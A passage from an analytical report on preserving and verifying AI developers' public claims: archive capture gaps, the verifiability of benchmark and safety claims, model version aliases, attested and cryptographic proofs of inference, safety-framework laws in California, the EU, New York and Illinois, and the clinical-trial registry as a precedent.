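| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | 46 days | Revised thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | – | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again |

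According to the changelog, the new weapons threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". Without version 1.1, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic raised the threshold or lowered it. More frequent visits by an ordinary crawler would not have helped, because it could not get through the portal. A crawler that could get through would have captured all three versions with monthly visits, if Anthropic kept each version on the portal until it issued the next.

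Incomplete copies can also distort a study. The public English record of Naver's 2024 framework is only a summary page. Zhu compared that page with the full text of version 2.0, so some commitments probably looked new only because the summary had left them out. Zhu warns that this makes the count of additions for Naver too high.

Benchmark records can be lost when their host closes. Papers with Code was a website that linked machine-learning papers to their software and collected benchmark results in public leaderboards. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025 and redirected its address to GitHub, so leaderboard links in older papers no longer lead to the evidence they cite. The site had offered its data for download, so copies of many result tables survive. But a downloaded table shows the scores on one day and may not show who entered them or how they had changed.

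### The chance of missing a version

The effect of infrequent visits is easy to calculate. Suppose an archive visits a page every T hours and a version stays online for d hours, where d is less than T. If the version is equally likely to appear at any point between two visits, the chance that the next visit comes within d hours is d/T. The chance of missing the version is therefore:

P(missed) = 1 − d/T

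With two visits a day, T is 12. The archive will miss a two-hour version with probability 1 − 2/12, or 83%.

A missing capture is then weak evidence that the version never existed. Suppose customers claim to have seen a two-hour version in 200 disputes, and they are right in 100 of them. The archive misses about 83 of the 100 real versions, and it has no capture in the other 100 disputes because there was nothing to capture. The customer is therefore right in 83 of the 183 disputes without a capture, so finding no capture should lower an auditor's estimate that the customer is right only from 50% to about 45%.

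| Interval between visits | Chance of missing a two-hour version | Estimate after finding no capture, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 92% | 48% |
| 12 hours | 83% | 45% |
| 6 hours | 67% | 40% |
| 3 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 2 hours or less | 0% | 0% |

For any starting estimate p and chance of missing m, the new estimate after finding no capture is pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p). An auditor who was 90% sure, perhaps because of a credible screenshot, would still be 88% sure after finding no capture in an archive that visits twice a day.

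The formula assumes evenly spaced visits. If the same number of visits come at random times, some bunch together and leave longer gaps, and the chance of a miss is e^(−d/T). For the two-hour version and an average of two visits a day, that is 85%. The difference is much larger for a version that stays up for as long as the average interval, which random visits would miss 37% of the time and evenly spaced visits would always catch. However, a developer who knows a regular schedule could publish just after one visit and restore the old text before the next.

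The formula also assumes that every visit succeeds. If a page was up for three months and an archive tried to fetch it every day, the formula gives no chance of a miss. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the site refused the crawler throughout, an auditor who was 50% sure the page was up should still be 17% sure after finding no capture. More visits by the same crawler wouldn't lower that number.

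### Dating a change

Captures show only that a page changed between two dates. Suppose Alder's page shows 81% on 14 March and 74% in the next capture, on 2 May. Alder changed the score at some point in those 49 days. If a customer signed a contract on 10 April, the captures don't show which score was on the page that day.

Another archive may narrow the interval. If it has a capture from 20 April that still shows 81%, Alder probably made the change in the last twelve days of the interval, and the customer probably saw the higher score. WARC headers sometimes include the date the server last modified a file, but that date comes from the developer and may refer to an unrelated edit.

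"Probably" is necessary because the score could have changed more than once. Two captures with the same number don't prove that the number stayed the same in between, as OpenAI's temporary changes to the Astra table show.

### What an auditor can conclude from silence

One authentic capture proves that a version of a page existed, but a version may also have existed without ever being captured. Frequent captures can still limit how long an uncaptured version could have lasted. If an archive captured Alder's page at noon every day from 1 March to 31 May, and every capture shows 74%, any other score that appeared between the first and last captures must have disappeared within 24 hours.

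Before drawing that conclusion, an auditor needs to confirm several things:

- The captures contain the file with the score, and the file's own date matches.
- The crawler received the real page and not a bot check.
- Alder kept the page at that address for the whole period.
- The archive had finished indexing its captures, and the lookup did not return an error.
- Nobody had captures removed.

If the auditor can't confirm these points, they can safely conclude only that no capture turned up. Either way, concluding that Alder never published 81% would go too far unless Alder's own complete records support it.

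A gap is not, by itself, evidence that the developer hid something. Crawler failures, default security settings and the archive's own breakdowns all produce gaps that can look deliberate to someone who already suspects the developer. A gap deserves more attention if captures are regular before and after it and missing only in the disputed week. The auditor should then ask the archive for its log of failed visits and removal requests. A request from the developer to remove exactly those captures would give some reason for suspicion, while a log full of server errors would suggest an innocent cause.

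### Comparing developers with uneven records

When an archive captures some companies' pages more often than others, the company it captures most often can look the least accurate. Suppose Alder and a rival, Birch Systems, each publish ten wrong scores in a year and correct each one after three days without announcing the correction. An archive that visits Alder's page daily and Birch's every 30 days will catch all ten of Alder's errors but, on average, only one of Birch's. A ranking based on these captures would make Alder look ten times as careless as Birch.

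An analyst could try to correct for this by dividing Birch's count by the chance of detecting each error, 3/30, so that one captured error becomes an estimate of ten. But the archive has a 35% chance of catching none of Birch's errors, and the estimate would then be zero. A sounder method is to reduce Alder's record to one capture every 30 days before comparing the two companies. This discards good evidence about Alder, so the analyst should report the full record separately.

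Gaps in web archives also limit what Zhu's nine replaced files show about individual developers. The files come from seven of the twelve companies, and Zhu found none at Amazon, Cohere, G42, Naver or NVIDIA. The manifest records where each file came from, but not how often the archive visited its address, so a reader can't tell whether those five companies replaced no files or whether nobody captured the replacements. Gaps affect the silent revision rate less, because Zhu calculated it from labelled versions, which developers usually list themselves.

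### Reporting coverage beside a finding

A finding about what a developer did or didn't change should come with enough detail for a reader to judge the gaps. For Alder's launch page, a report might include the following:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Period | 1 March to 31 May |
| Visits attempted | 92, one a day |
| Captures with the page's text | 88 |
| Failed visits | 3 refusals and 1 timeout |
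| Longest gap between copies of the text | 3 days |
| Captures that also include the score file | 80 |
| Longest gap between copies of the score file | 9 days |
| Known versions not retrieved | None |

The score file was missing from eight consecutive captures, so a different score could have been online for almost nine days. That gap is more useful to know about than the share of successful visits, 96%. A fair summary would be: "No score other than 74% appears in the 80 captures that include the score file. A different score could have appeared for up to nine days without being captured."

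A study of several developers should give these figures for each company, not just an overall average. It should also name the archives searched and the date of the search, because an archive may add or remove captures later. A study can report failed visits only if archivists logged them. If they saved only successful captures, a reader can't distinguish a day when the site refused the crawler from a day when the crawler never tried.

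## What a preserved claim does not show about the model

Suppose an archivist has a full set of timestamped captures of Alder Labs' launch page, and Alder admits that it published the 81% score for Heron 2. That settles whether Alder made the claim. A customer choosing a model probably cares more about whether anyone outside Alder could check the score, and whether it describes the model now served as Heron 2.

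An archive can't settle these two questions, though its captures may help. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. Alder might document its test well enough for anyone to repeat it in March, then replace the model in April. Or it might keep serving the model it tested but never release the test questions, in which case the score would still apply to the product but nobody could confirm it.

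### How many claims an outsider can check

In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. The audit tested whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it, and used a six-field rubric to judge the claim's reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the evaluation context.

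Some invented claims about Heron 2 show how these problems differ. "Heron 2 strongly resists misuse" is ambiguous, because no test result would clearly contradict it. "Heron 2 refused 98% of harmful requests" is specific, but the description of the test is incomplete if Alder doesn't disclose how many requests it sent or who judged the answers. If the requests are secret, an outsider can't repeat the test, however well Alder describes the rest of it.

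Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. Even if they were chosen at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 13 to 33%. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and from reports by the benchmark project HELM. It rated 38.1% of them as well supported, which may be an easier standard to meet than "directly verifiable". Support was weakest for safety claims, of which 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

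*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside tester had both published a result, the outside testers reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none.

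Readers can seldom compare two sources, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the survey had a result from only one party. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

### One name, many models

Customers' software usually requests a model by name through the developer's API. The name may be an alias, a label that the developer can point at a different model version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced one alias, "deepseek-chat", which the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered since May 2024. Over nineteen months it pointed to ten documented releases in turn, so a customer's program could receive answers from different models without any change to its code. As with ChatGPT's default model, an archived score for "deepseek-chat" is of little use without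 its date, and the archivist also needs DeepSeek's release notes to identify the model tested.

DeepSeek announced those releases, so they were not silent updates, Abraham and Bucknall's term for changes that materially affect what users experience and that the company does not disclose. Silent updates change the product, unlike Zhu's silent revisions, which change documents. A silent update can leave the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, unchanged. If Alder quietly loosens Heron 2's safety filter in April, the refusal rate in its March system card may no longer apply.

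The same model can also behave differently depending on who sells it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. Providers can also save money by running a model at lower numerical precision, which can change its answers. Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together discloses the precision it uses.

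### The scorecard and the chain of custody

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions about version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations and similar matters. They also used public documentation to score seven hosts, companies that serve other developers' models, on four questions. Six hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two.

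The developers' scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of a possible 37, with a mean of 16.4. Cohere came a point behind OpenAI but did slightly better as a percentage, since two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The individual findings are more useful than the totals:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in figures | 7 of 9 |
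| Documentation of a model version customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which version each alias currently means | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version behind a safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

The last two rows come from a test of what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, a legal term for the record of who has held a piece of evidence. They checked whether each developer's most recent safety evaluation named a unique model version, whether customers could still reach that version through the API, and whether the document gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. They found no complete chain at any of the nine developers.

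GPT-5, for example, is well documented, but an auditor can't tell which dated version produced its safety results. OpenAI's system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and nothing in the card connects the two sets of names.

Anthropic came closest. Its API has permanent identifiers, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company evaluated the final released version. However, some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to look for danger, but it means those figures don't describe the released version.

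Even a perfect identifier would not prove which model ran, because the model name in an API reply is only the developer's statement. Outsiders could test the served model themselves, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that ban benchmarking or restrict competitors in ways that might cover such tests.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then audited the evidence, more than 270 entries, to see whether it justified the scores, but did not score the companies independently. Some inconsistencies remain, such as the paper giving both three and four as the number of developers that document changes in the behaviour of existing models. The finding of zero complete chains is more reliable than the totals, because one counterexample would refute it and the researchers looked for them. However, it concerns only what the public can verify, and a developer may keep excellent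 internal records of which model it tested.

### Identifiers, hashes and test logs

The cheapest improvement would be for developers to print a permanent model version identifier beside every score and safety result. This costs almost nothing, and Anthropic has shown that a developer can do most of it. If a developer later serves a different model under that identifier, it will at least have clearly broken the commitment in the archived document.

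For open-weight models, a hash links a score to a model much more strongly. A tester publishes the hash of the weight files with the score, and anyone can download the files, recalculate the hash and rerun the test. This already works in practice, but it doesn't show which files a host is running. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator can use this hash to verify that the served model is the one tested. That seems too strong, because a customer who can't inspect Replicate's machines still has to trust that they run the files with that hash.

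A test log lets readers see how a score was produced. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes logs with the prompt, the model's answer and the score for every question. A reader could use them to find an answer that the software graded incorrectly, which would be impossible with only a percentage. At the time, Epoch also shared approximate copies of its test code and planned to publish which exact version produced each result.

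Epoch blocks automated visitors to its logs with a CAPTCHA to keep the questions out of models' training data, but this also blocks web archive crawlers. Publishing full logs would spoil a benchmark with secret questions, such as FrontierMath. A log also can't prove which model wrote the answers.

A signed evaluation record would put the model version or weight hash, hashes of the questions and harness, and the score in one statement, which the tester would sign and add to a transparency log. The tools for this exist, but Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt from a model provider comes from the party that customers suspect of cheating. An outside tester's signature is better evidence, provided the tester knows which model it was given.

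### Tests inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and sign a statement about what the program did. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to build a prototype for benchmarks:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a measurement of that software together with the key.
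2. The developer checks the signature and sends its model, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The auditor sends the test code and questions in the same way.
3. The enclave runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a transparency log.

Neither side sees the other's secrets. The developer can later run the same model for customers in an enclave, which signs each answer with the hash of the audited model. That would show whether an old score describes the model now in use.

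The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (weights), on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors (GPUs). This version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure seems to leave out the enclave. Their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave, $2.61 for similar processors without one and $0.12 for the GPU, which makes the full cost about 48 times the GPU's. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes.

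Enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, according to the paper. Readers would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such enclaves.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof avoids the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to the root of a Merkle tree, then produces a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without running the model. At least in the strictest systems, no one can feasibly produce a valid proof for an answer from a different model.

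Researchers have made these proofs far more practical, but producing one still takes much more computation than running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports one of the best results for an open model. The table also includes Anthropic's FlashProve, with figures that Solberg and Song report. The older system zkLLM is included too, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured it in only one or two runs per setting.

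| System | Model in the test | Measured cost | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 249 to 341 times an ordinary run | Proves an approximation of the model |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times an ordinary run | Proofs gradually reveal the weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times the time needed to process the prompt | Checks one token per proof by default |
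| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds of GPU time per proof | Tolerates some cheating |

The computing overheads have different baselines, so they can't be ranked reliably. Measurements of the same system can also disagree. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* timed zkLLM at 34 to 48 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for a model of the same size. The second paper proposes a faster method that takes about 12 milliseconds to verify, but its security depends partly on assumptions about how different models behave.

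A modest test of an open model is already affordable. Sable's proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, so a benchmark with 1,000 such requests would cost $64 and take about 26 hours. A closed model is harder to test this way because the proofs can leak its weights. Solberg estimates that this would take about 20,000 proofs, or twenty benchmarks of that size. FlashProve avoids this problem by hiding the weights.

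Exact proofs require exact arithmetic, which ordinary AI services don't use. Sable therefore proves the computations of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. The modified model's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the modification changed the MMLU score by no more than 1.6 points, so the loss may be acceptable. But the proof covers only the modified model's score, and customers get that model only if the developer serves it.

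FlashProve-Next is meant to work with a developer's ordinary service by checking random samples of the computation. Under its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, would fail the check because it affects nearly the whole answer. Stricter settings are available at a higher cost.

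These systems prove which model produced an answer, and enclaves can also prove how the software scored it. Neither proof shows that the test was fair. Alder could train Heron 2 on the test questions or, unless it had to log every run, publish only the best of several attested runs. *Don't Trust the Process* warns that verifiability can undermine accountability, and a badge reading "cryptographically verified" could lead readers to trust a weak benchmark more than they should.

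### Is an uncheckable claim worth archiving?

If outsiders can check only a fifth of developers' claims, one could argue that most of what archivists preserve is advertising. An exact copy of an untestable claim might even make the claim look more credible. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) recommends, in the related case of training data, that lawmakers not require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create the means to verify them.

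An archive can't replace an audit, but a reader can often show that two statements conflict without knowing which is true. For example, OpenAI gave two conflicting explanations for GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score, and nobody could have compared them if the first had disappeared. Companies have reason to take such conflicts seriously. Three lawyers, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that others may compare a company's required AI disclosures with what it tells investors and customers, and that discrepancies can lead to litigation.

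Promises are useful for the same reason. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using what the companies had disclosed about their behaviour. The average score was 52% overall and 17% for the security of model weights. Such a comparison needs the original promise, because a company that can rewrite its promise to match its conduct will always appear to have kept it.

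A claim can also become checkable later, when a developer releases a model's weights or a court obtains its test records. Suppose Alder states in Heron 2's system card in March that it ran every safety test on the released version. In November, internal logs show that the tests ended a week before Alder finished training. Because the March card was archived, Alder can't credibly reply that it only claimed to have tested "a near-final version".

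Archiving is much less useful for vague claims. "Heron 2 is our safest model yet" will be as hard to contradict in ten years as it is now. So an archivist who can't save everything should start with claims that contain a number, a named model version or a promise.

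## Legal duties to publish, explain and keep revisions

The law now requires AI developers to make some of the promises that archivists save. California, the European Union, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that call for large AI developers to write a safety framework. The rules also cover changes to the framework.

The three state laws are close copies of one another. Their main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In the EU, the AI Act sets general duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

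| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| What the developer publishes | Its framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where necessary | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
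| What it explains when the framework changes | Why it made a material modification, within 30 days | How and why it changed the framework, in a changelog for the regulator | As in California | As in California |
| What it keeps | Information it redacted, for five years | Model documentation, including earlier versions, for ten years | As in California | As in California, plus the full audit report until five years after the model's withdrawal |
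| Who sees more than the public | A state office receives summaries of risks from internal use | The EU's AI Office receives the full framework and every update | As in California | An auditor sees unredacted documents; a state agency receives the internal-use summaries |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

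### The state laws

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, sets out the model for the other two states. A large developer must publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The developer therefore seems free to use a changed framework for up to 30 days before the public can read it.

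The statute does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). Zhu applies "material" to each commitment, whereas the statute applies it to the framework as a whole. Under the statute, Alder Labs could replace its outside testing laboratory in one edit, lengthen the interval between tests in another, and argue that neither edit was material.

The transparency report for each new model must include the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The duty to justify changes covers only the framework, so a developer that edits a system card after launch doesn't have to explain the edit under that rule. None of these duties cover scores for coding or mathematics. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about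 catastrophic risk, wherever they publish them, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

The law requires a developer that redacts part of a document to keep the redacted information for five years. It does not require developers to keep unredacted documents after replacing them, so a developer that publishes everything can have a weaker duty to preserve its record than one that redacts.

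New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. The duties to justify changes and keep redacted information match California's. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has an addition that matters for archives, which lets the state office that administers the law consider further publication requirements and have developers send it their frameworks.

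Illinois goes further than either state. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then compare two versions field by field. From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the publication rules. The auditor may see "all unredacted versions of materials published" under the Act, which could include superseded frameworks if the developer still has them. The auditor would need the old text to judge whether a modification was material, but the Act doesn't clearly require the developer to keep it.

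California, New York and Illinois all let developers follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's rules on reporting incidents, but only Illinois lets the standard replace the whole Act. The federal standard would have to include equivalent incident reports and audits. The conditions don't specifically require a duty to explain revisions, so developers who follow the standard in Illinois might not have to explain theirs.

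### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and supply it on request to the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits companies that sign it to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to attach a changelog to each update, with a version number, a date and a description of how and why the text changed. They must send the update to the AI Office within five business days. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

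The public gets much less. The commitment, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, is to publish summarised versions of the framework and model reports "as necessary". Summaries also make it hard to compare versions, as Naver's framework showed.

The EU rules are nevertheless the only ones of the four that expressly require developers to keep superseded documents. ISMS.online, a compliance company, notes that signatories must keep previous versions of their model documentation for up to ten years. That documentation covers technical matters such as a model's design and is meant for the AI Office and companies that build on the model, so an outsider who wants last year's framework still has to find a copy elsewhere.

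### Enforcement as of December 2026

Only the Californian and European rules were in force by December 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not request information or order a model's recall until August 2026, a year after the duties began. In California, the Attorney General is responsible for enforcing the rules (Morrison Foerster, 2025). There seems to be no public record of a penalty in either place over a revised framework.

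In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that, on the group's reading, OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune. SB 53 obliges a developer to follow its framework, so anyone judging such a dispute needs the exact wording in force on the release date.

A regulator might be more interested in the new version of its framework that xAI issued in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. Zhu's data show 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and Zhu found no explanation for any of them. This does not prove a violation, because xAI may fall outside the law's definition of a large developer, may have published a justification that Zhu missed, or may regard the modification as immaterial. But it is easy to check whether a justification exists,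 and the Attorney General could begin by asking xAI for one.

### Justifying a change and listing every change

A justification gives the reasons for a revision, while a list, which Zhu calls an enumeration, identifies each commitment that changed and in which direction. Suppose Alder publishes this justification with its new framework: "We have revised our testing policy to reflect what we learned from Heron 2 and to give our safety team more flexibility." It may be honest, but readers would not learn from it that Alder had stopped using an outside laboratory, doubled the interval between biological-risk tests and changed "will pause" to "may pause".

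A list would give the old and new wording of those three changes and mark each new version as weaker, but it might leave out the reasons. Readers would want to know whether the laboratory had closed or Alder had simply wanted to save money, so a complete account needs both the changes and the reasons for them.

A strict reading of SB 53 could bring the two closer together. The law requires a justification "for that modification", and a developer can hardly justify a change without identifying it. If each altered commitment counted as a separate modification, Alder would owe three explanations. Zhu reads the duty as applying to the document as a whole, which fits the wording at least as well. No court appears to have decided the point.

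### Zhu's argument for a duty to list changes

Zhu proposes that the law should make developers list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The argument has five premises:

1. Regulators, auditors and the public use frameworks to hold developers to their promises, which they can't do if a promise changes without their noticing.
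2. Developers' own accounts fail to properly identify most material changes.
3. A developer can satisfy the present duties with an account that names only a broad class of changes.
4. Longer explanations do not solve the problem, but a complete list does.
5. Developers won't reliably publish such a list unless the law requires it.

The first premise is hard to dispute now that two jurisdictions have given frameworks legal weight. Zhu adds that an auditor who has only the current text will treat any standard that was weakened without announcement as the normal one. The second premise rests on the rate of silent revisions, which depends on how one counts partial announcements.

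Premise 3 is a legal interpretation, and it is stronger for California than for the EU. The justification required in California only has to explain why the framework changed. The EU changelog must also describe how it changed, and the AI Office could insist on detail. Neither text requires an entry for each commitment.

Zhu supports premise 4 partly by comparing revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions that had an account and 67% for the five later ones. This is weak evidence that the duty to justify changes had no effect. A seven-point gap could easily arise by chance, the companies differ between the groups, and one later revision is from Naver, a Korean company that the Californian law may not cover. The premise doesn't depend on this comparison, however, because a justification of any length can leave out most material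 changes, whereas a list of every material change by definition leaves out none.

For premise 5, Zhu points to Anthropic, which has published redlines for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest, and has withdrawn three versions of its compliance framework. The framework commits Anthropic to a justification within thirty days, in nearly the words of SB 53, and adds a changelog, which shows how little more a law would have to require. One company's record can't establish what the others would do, but Anthropic is the most forthcoming of the twelve in this respect, so the others are unlikely to do better unprompted.

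### Objections to the proposal

Outsiders can compare two versions of a framework themselves only if both are available, and the old one may be missing, as with Anthropic's withdrawn documents. When both are available, free software can produce a redline in seconds, so a law that required only a redline would add little to one that required developers to keep old versions online. Somebody still has to decide which edits alter a commitment, and unless the developer does this once, every regulator, journalist and customer has to do it separately. A list from the developer has the further advantage that a seriously misleading one could bring a fine, since it is a statement about the developer's own framework.

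Having to list changes might also discourage developers from improving their frameworks. The listing itself takes little time. If Alder's staff spent ten minutes on each entry, even a revision with 86 material changes, like Anthropic's version 3.0, would take them about fourteen hours, and the people who drafted it presumably know what they altered. The greater worry is that a company that must announce every weakening may keep an outdated rule to avoid bad publicity, or write vaguer promises from the start so that it never has to list a change to them. A detailed framework also creates more entries than a vague one, which would penalise the more careful developer. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting minimum content for frameworks and letting developers print their reasons beside each entry, but they probably can't remove it.

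A redline, meanwhile, shows how the wording changed but not which changes matter. Zhu accepts this, and warns that developers could comply in form alone by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. After a complete rewrite, a redline may mark nearly every line. The proposal is also inconsistent, because Zhu writes that a redline satisfies the duty "mechanically" even though the duty includes stating each change's direction, which a redline alone doesn't do. It would be better to require both a list and a redline. Readers could find the important changes in the list and use the redline to check whether the developer had left anything out.

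### Records at broker-dealers

Other industries already have rules for preserving records. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves to keep many of their business records for three or six years. For electronic records, the rule long accepted only storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since January 2023, firms may instead use a system with a full audit trail. The system must record the time of every change and deletion and, where applicable, who made it, and it must allow the firm to re-create the original.

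An AI law could offer the same choice, letting Alder either lock each published framework or keep an edit history from which anyone with access could rebuild every version. The rule is a limited precedent because it serves government examiners and not the public. The firm also usually runs the system, so an examiner who suspects it of fraud would still want outside evidence.

### Clinical trial registries and COMPare

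Clinical trials offer a closer comparison because the record is public. Researchers register a trial's planned outcomes, such as deaths within a year, before they enrol patients. If they could choose the outcomes afterwards, they could measure twenty things and report the two that came out well. Researchers can edit their entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry run by the US National Library of Medicine, but they can't remove earlier versions, and readers can compare them all.

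Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked published papers against registered plans in a project called COMPare. For six weeks in late 2015, they examined every trial in five leading medical journals. They took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol written before the trial began or, if no such protocol was public, from the registry. They looked for those outcomes in the published paper and accepted any change declared there. When they found undeclared changes, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

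| COMPare result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Trials examined | 67 |
| Planned primary outcomes correctly reported, on average | 76% |
| Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported, on average | 55% |
| New outcomes added without saying so, on average per trial | 5.4 |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 (87%) |
| Letters the journals published | 23 (40%) |
| Median delay before publication | 99 days |

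The *BMJ* corrected one of its papers, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the letters. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the article with the registration and protocol themselves, an objection that could also be raised against Zhu's proposal. That comparison took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial.

All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline under which authors should declare and explain any change to a trial's outcomes, but most of the papers still fell short of it. A legal duty on AI developers to list changes is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless somebody checks the lists and can impose a penalty. The registries did make it possible to discover the failures. Earlier, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that the registered and published primary outcomes differed in 46 of 147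 properly registered trials. The change favoured a statistically significant result in 19 of the 23 cases where they could judge its effect.

### What none of the AI laws requires

None of the four regimes gives the public anything like a trial registry's version history. Their texts do not require a developer to:

- list each changed commitment and its direction
- keep superseded frameworks online or at a permanent address
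- deposit copies with an independent archive
- publish a hash, trusted timestamp or signature with a document
- explain a changed benchmark score in a launch post

The AI Office has the closest thing to an independent collection, because it receives every signatory's updates. Zhu notes that it could already calculate a silent revision rate for each signatory. But EU law requires the Office to protect confidential information, and the Code does not guarantee outsiders access to the successive updates.

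New York could go further without a new law, because its office could use its rulemaking power to require developers to submit each version of their framework, and perhaps a list of changes. The RAISE Act's exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports and internal risk assessments but doesn't list frameworks. A journalist could then ask the state for an old version that the developer had deleted, unless another exemption applied, such as the one for trade secrets.

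## How to run an independent archive

Several projects already do part of the collecting that the law leaves to outsiders.

### Existing projects

Open Terms Archive is free software for tracking changes to the terms of online services, such as privacy policies. Anyone can run it on their own server to build a collection. Since 11 November 2025, Open Terms Archive's generative AI collection has covered 56 documents from 12 services, and a server in Bremen fetches each document twice a day. The Platform Governance Archive, a research project at the University of Bremen, reuses the data.

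An earlier collection ran from 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025 and covered 141 documents from 48 services. Open Terms Archive says that a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po started it to study how AI services responded to draft laws, and that volunteers took over when the research ended. The newer collection has only 12 services, so it leaves out at least 36 of the earlier 48.

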